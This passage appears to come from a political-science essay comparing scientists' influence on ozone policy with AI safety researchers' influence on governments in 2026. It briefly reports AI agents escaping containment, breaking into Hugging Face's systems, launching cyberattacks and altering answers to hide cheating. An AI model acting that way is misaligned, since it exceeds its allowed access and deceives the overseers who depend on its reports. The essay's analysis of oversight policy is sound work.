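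| October 2026 | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | An international body for containment standards and incident reports |
| November 2026 | Safety researchers, AI ethicists, accelerationists and others | Rejection of one company's conduct, with no specific measure |

The two letters that brought together the most opposed groups, in May 2023 and November 2026, contained no proposals that a legislature could enact. The letter of October 2026 is more useful to a government. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that Hinton, Bengio and the other signatories wanted developers to isolate advanced models from external networks at first and to submit to independent oversight. They also wanted a new international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents, with the registry eventually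 made public.

David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the request, told Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, that the drafters had first talked to people in both the AI and computer security communities. Security specialists don't need an opinion about superintelligence to think that a model under test should not be able to break into another company. The request relies on incidents that had already happened, so people can support it without accepting the whole argument about loss of control.

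LeCun did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk. But if poor engineering let the models out, he should want better containment, which is half of what the letter calls for. He could still think a new international body is the wrong way to achieve it.

Companies disagree with the letter more about enforcement than about the measures. A month earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed an accord with the White House that committed them to voluntary safety measures but had no formal means of enforcement. The scientists replied that voluntary commitments were not enough. The sides have some common ground even on enforcement. Anthropic backed SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Encode,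 where Calvin works, was one of the law's sponsors. Amodei and Calvin had both already supported the law when they argued in public about what Anthropic is.

Few AI safety researchers would oppose a government request for incident reports, whatever they think of Anthropic. The same is probably true of outside testing. This agreement is modest, but the ozone case suggests that modest agreements can lead to stronger ones. In March 1985 about 20 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research and exchange information but did not limit any chemicals. It gave negotiators a framework for the Montreal Protocol two years later.

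By 1987 everyone in the ozone network agreed on the next step after sharing data and differed only on how large it should be. A public registry of AI incidents would not create that kind of agreement. If it recorded many cases of AI systems escaping, LeCun would probably call for better engineering, Amodei for vetting before release, and Soares for a halt.

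## Whether experts can change what states want

Haas claimed that experts on ozone changed what some governments took their own interests to be, and not only which policies they adopted. A government could set up a public registry of AI incidents without changing its mind about AI. It might do so to reassure voters, or because the companies had already agreed to file the reports.

### Four kinds of influence

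Experts can influence a government in at least four ways, and each needs different evidence:

1. They gain a hearing when officials listen to them. Invitations, testimony and meetings are enough to show this.
2. They set the agenda when a government takes up a question it would otherwise have left alone. The evidence would be that the question reached formal meetings after the experts raised it, and in their terms.
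3. They change a policy when the government does something other than what it had planned. To show this we need to know the earlier plan and to rule out other causes, such as public anger or a rival's move.
4. They change state interests when a government revises its view of what it stands to gain or lose. It should then accept costs it used to refuse, give the new reasons in private as well as in public, and keep its position after the headlines fade or the minister leaves.

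The fourth kind doesn't require new values. A minister who already wants less skin cancer only has to learn that CFCs affect it. Haas writes that experts can either tell officials what the officials' interests are or point out features of a problem from which officials work out their interests themselves. The second way is harder to detect, because officials who reach a conclusion themselves rarely credit the experts.

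In the journal issue that Haas edited, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists behind the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War. He found that experts could agree only on matters far removed from the political dispute. Haas concluded that experts can shape the form a policy takes, but that the distribution of power still strongly affects how far states follow them.

### From spray cans to a phase-out

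In the mid-1970s about half the CFCs that Americans used went into spray cans. Replacing them was easy, since deodorant works as well with another propellant or as a roll-on, and many customers had switched before the 1978 restrictions took effect. The European Community took weaker measures. In 1980 it asked for a 30 percent cut in spray-can use and froze production capacity, but the freeze made little difference because factories weren't using all the capacity they had.

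American producers had therefore lost a large market that their European competitors mostly kept. At first they fought any further rules, and in 1980 they and CFC users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against them. But the EPA's court deadline made new American limits look likely, this time on refrigerants, foams and solvents. If there had to be limits, the producers wanted foreign companies to face the same ones. In 1986 the Alliance accepted the idea of an international limit on growth.

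DuPont's change of position mattered most. According to Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, the company declared in 1986 that it supported international rules to cap the growth of CFC emissions, breaking up the industry's united front. France's Atochem kept opposing the treaty until negotiations ended. The rules DuPont supported were much weaker than the treaty governments signed a year later, because a cap on growth would have let emissions continue at their existing level.

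By then DuPont had some reason to think it could replace CFCs. It had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, and in 1986, before the treaty, it decided to revive the programme. It committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. One of the main candidates was HFC-134a, a chlorine-free refrigerant. In 1988 the trade press did not expect anyone to produce it commercially before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start commercial production by the end of 1990.

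On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel announced that ozone had declined over the northern mid-latitudes. Nine days later DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Its science adviser, Mack McFarland, had taken part in the panel's work. Commercial prospects for substitutes can't have changed much in three weeks, so the new finding probably explains the timing. But a company with nothing else to sell might have interpreted the same finding differently.

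### What moved Washington and DuPont

Haas thought the experts mattered most through their influence on the US government and DuPont, the largest CFC producer. Once the United States might restrict CFCs alone and DuPont had accepted limits, other governments had to plan for a shrinking market whatever they thought of the chemistry. On this account, the scientists needed to persuade only the US government and DuPont.

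Grundmann thinks such accounts give scientific agreement too much credit. Governments signed the treaty while scientists still disagreed about the ozone hole, whereas climate rules have been much weaker despite a much firmer scientific consensus. If he is right, consensus was neither necessary nor sufficient for strong policy, and pressure from leading countries and the availability of replacements mattered more. This is a good argument against the idea that ministers wait for scientists to agree before acting. It works less well against Haas, who counted officials as part of the network and claimed that the network's interpretation of the problem mattered. That interpretation could influence policy before anyone had settled every cause.

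Falkner objects that negotiators had to rely on chemical companies to tell them how fast CFCs could be cut, because governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find substitutes. He uses the term "technological power" for a company's ability to shape policy through its decisions about which technologies to develop. He mostly studies the years from 1988 to 1995, so his evidence bears more on how quickly governments got rid of CFCs than on why they first agreed to limit them.

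Some of that evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that states simply followed scientific advice. The 1987 treaty left out HCFCs, which are similar to CFCs but do less damage to ozone, and which the industry wanted to sell as replacements. As early as 1988, scientists warned that one of them, HCFC-22, might soon be an unacceptable substitute. Officials in North America and Europe wanted replacements on the market quickly and largely ignored the warning, and governments didn't agree to control HCFCs until 1992. So similar experts had less influence when they warned about a substitute. The comparison is imperfect, because a kilogram of HCFC-22 destroys only about a twentieth as much ozone as a kilogram of CFC-11, and waiting therefore did less harm.

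Falkner also describes a near reversal of roles. In the mid-1980s the United States had argued for a comprehensive treaty and the Europeans had resisted. By the early 1990s Britain's ICI had chosen HFCs, while DuPont and Atochem were also selling HCFCs, and European governments other than France were campaigning for an early end to some of the transitional chemicals. Every government had the same scientific assessments, but their positions differed roughly in line with the products their companies sold.

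The leading producers may have had a further commercial motive. In *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, the political scientist Adil Najam says they felt growing competition from Mexico, India, China and South Africa. A treaty would hurt the leading producers less than those rivals, because they could switch to substitutes sooner.

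But commercial interests don't easily explain how the change began. Without the warning of 1974, DuPont would have had no reason to spend $70 million on replacing a profitable product, and no American law would have threatened its sales. In Britain, either experts or industry could have caused the change in policy. The government's official advisers came round to the American view of the atmosphere in 1987 and 1988, while ICI was persuading the government that an early switch to HFCs was feasible. In March 1989, London hosted an international conference on saving the ozone layer. The most defensible conclusion is that experts changed what the United States wanted, on an issue where achieving it turned out to be cheap.

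### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

AI safety researchers have now had a hearing at the highest level. On 23 September 2026, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The speakers from outside government were Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into that July.

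As co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, Bengio told ambassadors that agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, saying the race was "the product of choices", and urged governments to license frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) adds that he wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them.

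The two company heads also warned of loss of control. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, and he asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to check what frontier models can do.

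The British and American governments responded very differently. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads, "We cannot ignore them because they are right", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure".

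China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, also warned against forming technological cliques and urged countries to promote open-source models, which is China's own approach. Shang and Tan's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026) reports that Russia wanted each state to set its own controls and any talks to be held between governments and decided by consensus.

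The meeting shows that experts gained a hearing, although they shared it with the companies. There is also decent evidence that they helped set the agenda. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at that month's General Assembly, up from five statements four years earlier. The summer's incidents must explain part of this rise, but experts helped to interpret them. The UN panel published a brief on the Hugging Face hack just as the Assembly opened. The hack might have been seen as one company's poor security, but the Council discussed it as a case of possible loss of control, the term that AI safety researchers had been using for years.

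Changes of policy or interest are much harder to find. The meeting was a briefing, so nobody had to vote. Britain had set up its AI safety taskforce three years before, and Miliband's speech fitted its existing position. China gives away powerful models and faces American limits on advanced chips, so it has its own reasons to speak against technological cliques. Kratsios heard Bengio's case and rejected its main conclusion. We can't tell from the speeches alone whether a government has changed its mind or found a better argument for an existing policy.

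Dealings between Washington and Beijing are more informative. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open official talks on AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the last such dialogue had taken place two years earlier. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the two governments had a narrow deal on AI incidents by the time of the General Assembly. Evidently, a government that rejects global structures can still want information about its rival's accidents.

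Experts had some part in this. About two weeks before the May summit, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren travelled to China as private researchers and policy specialists to make the case about loss of control (*Ahead of Beijing*, 2026). But AI was already on the summit's agenda, and the July hack gave both governments a reason to talk about incidents. The trip shows that the three had access to Chinese counterparts, but not that they changed the result.

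### What changed in Washington

American policy on AI changed during 2026. Trump had scrapped President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In May 2026 he called off the signing of a new order because he disliked the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters (Fortune, 2026). In June he signed a revised version. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the draft had given the government up to 90 days to review advanced models before release, and that the final order cut this to 30. Reviews are voluntary, and the order rules out any mandatory approval process, as The Decoder points out.

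The administration's tone seems to have changed because of a demonstration rather than an argument. NOTUS, a Washington news organisation, reported that the shift came after Anthropic's Claude Mythos alarmed the intelligence community with its ability to find security flaws. Intelligence officials already saw protecting American networks as their job, and they learned that an AI model could threaten those networks.

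That meets part of the test for a change in state interests, but only on cybersecurity. A government can fear hackers who use AI without believing that AI itself might escape control. Trump's remark in May and Kratsios's speech in September express the same priority on whether to slow development, the question that matters most to AI safety researchers.

When the White House announced its voluntary accord with six companies in late September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Dates followed in December, when the companies agreed terms with the government's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal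 team to monitor model safety, announce a timetable for technical controls, and hire an external auditor, who has no deadline for finishing. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance.

AI safety groups had asked for a different kind of audit. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for mandatory, independent audits and binding government standards (ARI, 2026). The arrangement the White House obtained looks similar but is not compulsory. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body, which would give those worried about capture a new example. This fits Haas's remark about form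 and power rather well, since experts supplied the idea of an outside auditor and the administration decided how much force it would have.

### Three proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress want to go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

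| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would require | Who would do the testing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Not law; no formal Republican co-sponsor |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Independent organisations | Not law; no Republican backer |
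| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Models that meet standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft; one Republican backer |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of them. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think officials could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. AI safety researchers worried about such research long before most politicians had heard of it, so a draft law that could restrict it is better evidence of their influence than a speech would be.

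Under the draft, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of task that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in that time (2^(18/7) ≈ 5.9). Officials would then be applying the rules to models very different from the ones they were written for.

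Publishing a bill takes a member of Congress little effort. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The sponsors of these three bills will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the new Congress in January. Democrats will control it, which should help, but Trump could still veto a bill he opposes.

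Members of both parties are nonetheless interested in AI legislation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Experts have so far changed several legislators' proposals but not the country's legal requirements.

### What a government would have to give up

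The American government could calculate that ozone controls would benefit the United States whatever other countries did. In 1987 the EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run. It put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part and about $1.4 trillion if the United States cut CFCs alone. These figures depend heavily on how one values lives far in the future, but the benefits of acting alone would exceed the costs even if the EPA had overestimated those benefits by a factor of 60.

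Giving up CFCs took little sacrifice because people could keep their refrigerators with a different chemical inside, and hardly anyone minded a different hairspray. AI has no such substitute, because nobody can yet offer a model that is as useful as the most capable ones and that experts agree is safe. Bengio wants governments to support technical methods for making AI safe by design, which could one day provide one. But customers and armies want the same general ability that worries AI safety researchers, whereas CFCs were dangerous because of their chlorine, which no customer wanted in the upper atmosphere.

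Governments also value AI for reasons that don't apply to refrigerants. Quartz (2026) lists uses ranging from strengthening armed forces to attacking power grids and financial systems. The United States restricts exports of some advanced chips to China and is considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models. China has been discussing limiting foreign access to its best models.

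An example with invented numbers shows how rivalry affects a government's choice. Suppose two rival governments each count the loss from an AI catastrophe as 100 and the loss from losing ground to the other as 5. If one slows down alone, the chance of catastrophe falls by 2 percentage points. That is worth 2, less than the 5 it would lose, so it prefers to race. If both slow down, the chance falls by 10 points, which is worth 10 to each, and neither loses ground. Both would therefore choose a joint slowdown, but neither will slow down first.

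Experts could change this in two ways. If they convinced the government that slowing down alone would cut the risk by 6 points, it would slow down, since 6 is more than 5, even though it cared about its lead as much as before. Or they could find a way for each country to check on the other, which would make a joint slowdown believable. The first requires a measurement of risk that nobody has been able to make. The second looks more promising, and Amodei's proposal for verification is along those lines. But *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises the two countries to exchange technical practices and not to attempt an arms-control deal. It also advises keeping export controls out of the negotiations, which would rule out offering chips in return for inspections. The Montreal Protocol had inducements of that sort, restricting trade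 with countries that stayed out and later offering poorer members money to switch.

AI also looks easier to govern because few companies develop frontier models, and a small group is easier to bargain with. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and only six companies signed the White House accord. But those six are only the American developers, and anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it after its developer decides to withdraw it.

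The heads of AI companies also publicly ask for rules, which DuPont did only after years of resistance. We should judge such requests by what the companies would accept. DuPont put tens of millions of dollars into substitutes and then gave up its product. Anthropic's leaked draft bill is less encouraging. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

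Because the draft would also have overridden state laws, what happened with spray cans may happen again. Strict rules in one place give companies a reason to want equal rules everywhere, but the equal rules can be weak. DuPont asked only for a cap on growth, and a government that already wanted more turned that into a 50 percent cut. A weak proposal from a company might be a useful opening bid if Congress had a regulator's draft to set against Anthropic's, but without one, the company's proposal may be the only finished text Congress has.

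### Cross's five conditions

The political scientist Mai'a Cross has proposed five conditions under which epistemic communities are more likely to persuade. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied them to AI and was optimistic about each. In Belfield's summary, the conditions are:

- The issue is uncertain and salient, so officials want help with it.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand what they and other players want.
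- There is "policy field coherence", meaning that respected numbers exist, the problem involves technical systems, and the experts' goals are compatible with the norms of existing institutions.
- The experts act in an early or technocratic phase, before politicians have taken fixed positions.
- They are credible, and form a more cohesive and certain coalition than their competitors.

Belfield's "AI community" included engineers, campaigners and some other technology workers as well as AI safety researchers. Two of its main projects were seeking a ban on autonomous weapons and resisting military contracts. Some of the best evidence of success came from inside companies. In 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Persuading an employer that badly needs its staff is different from persuading a state. On autonomous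 weapons, Belfield claimed only that the community had put the subject firmly on the international agenda, and conceded that it had not obtained a ban.

| Condition | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain and salient issue | Met, though the sense of crisis might fade | Strongly met |
| Access and understanding | Met | Met, but weaker in Washington |
| Policy field coherence | Met, with better data to come | Partly met |
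| Early or technocratic phase | Met, though the terms of debate would harden | Mostly lost |
| Credible and more cohesive coalition | Met in some respects, with cohesion the key open question | Doubtful |

AI safety is far more salient than it was in 2020. The sense of crisis persisted as the subject grew familiar, because new models and incidents kept renewing it. Uncertainty also remains, although a president who is sure that the country must stay ahead of China may not feel uncertain about the country's goals, which is the uncertainty that matters here.

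AI safety researchers have excellent access at the United Nations and in London. Their access is weaker in Washington, where the December deadlines came out of a meeting between officials and companies. Understanding the other parties is a separate skill. MacCarthy and Schonander urge the United States and China to send technical experts with senior officials to their talks, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled.

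Belfield expected better numbers to improve policy field coherence, and many more numbers are now available. Those that measure what models can do are respected, but no estimate of the risk of catastrophe is respected as much. Belfield had foreseen a similar gap for autonomous weapons, because campaigners could not produce figures on humanitarian harm before anyone had used the weapons. AI safety researchers' ideas fit existing norms much better in Brussels than in Washington.

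The fourth condition has changed most. In 2020, much of the work was writing principles and advising on national strategies, and few politicians paid attention. Now presidents discuss AI at summits, and Hashim and colleagues' publication has run a special series on AI's role in the 2028 election. Belfield predicted this, writing that the window of influence might shrink but was unlikely to close. That still seems right, because someone has to decide what an external auditor must examine and what counts as an incident. These are technical questions that affect few votes, so experts may have more influence over them than over whether to slow development.

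The fifth condition is relative, so the quarrels over Anthropic matter only if the other side is more united. It may not be, since some companies ask for binding rules while others resist them, and the administration was divided over the June order. AI safety groups can also still work together for a specific purpose. The September letter brought the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Encode and the Future of Life Institute together with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. But Cross asks for certainty as well as cohesion, and AI experts aren't certain about loss of control.

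A high score might still not be enough, because Cross's list leaves out how much a government would have to give up to follow the advice. The scientists who warned about HCFC-22 in 1988 would have scored about as well as those who warned about CFCs, but governments took four years to act. Belfield also left this out when forecasting how persuasive the AI community would be, at a time when states would have had to give up much less to follow its advice than they would now.
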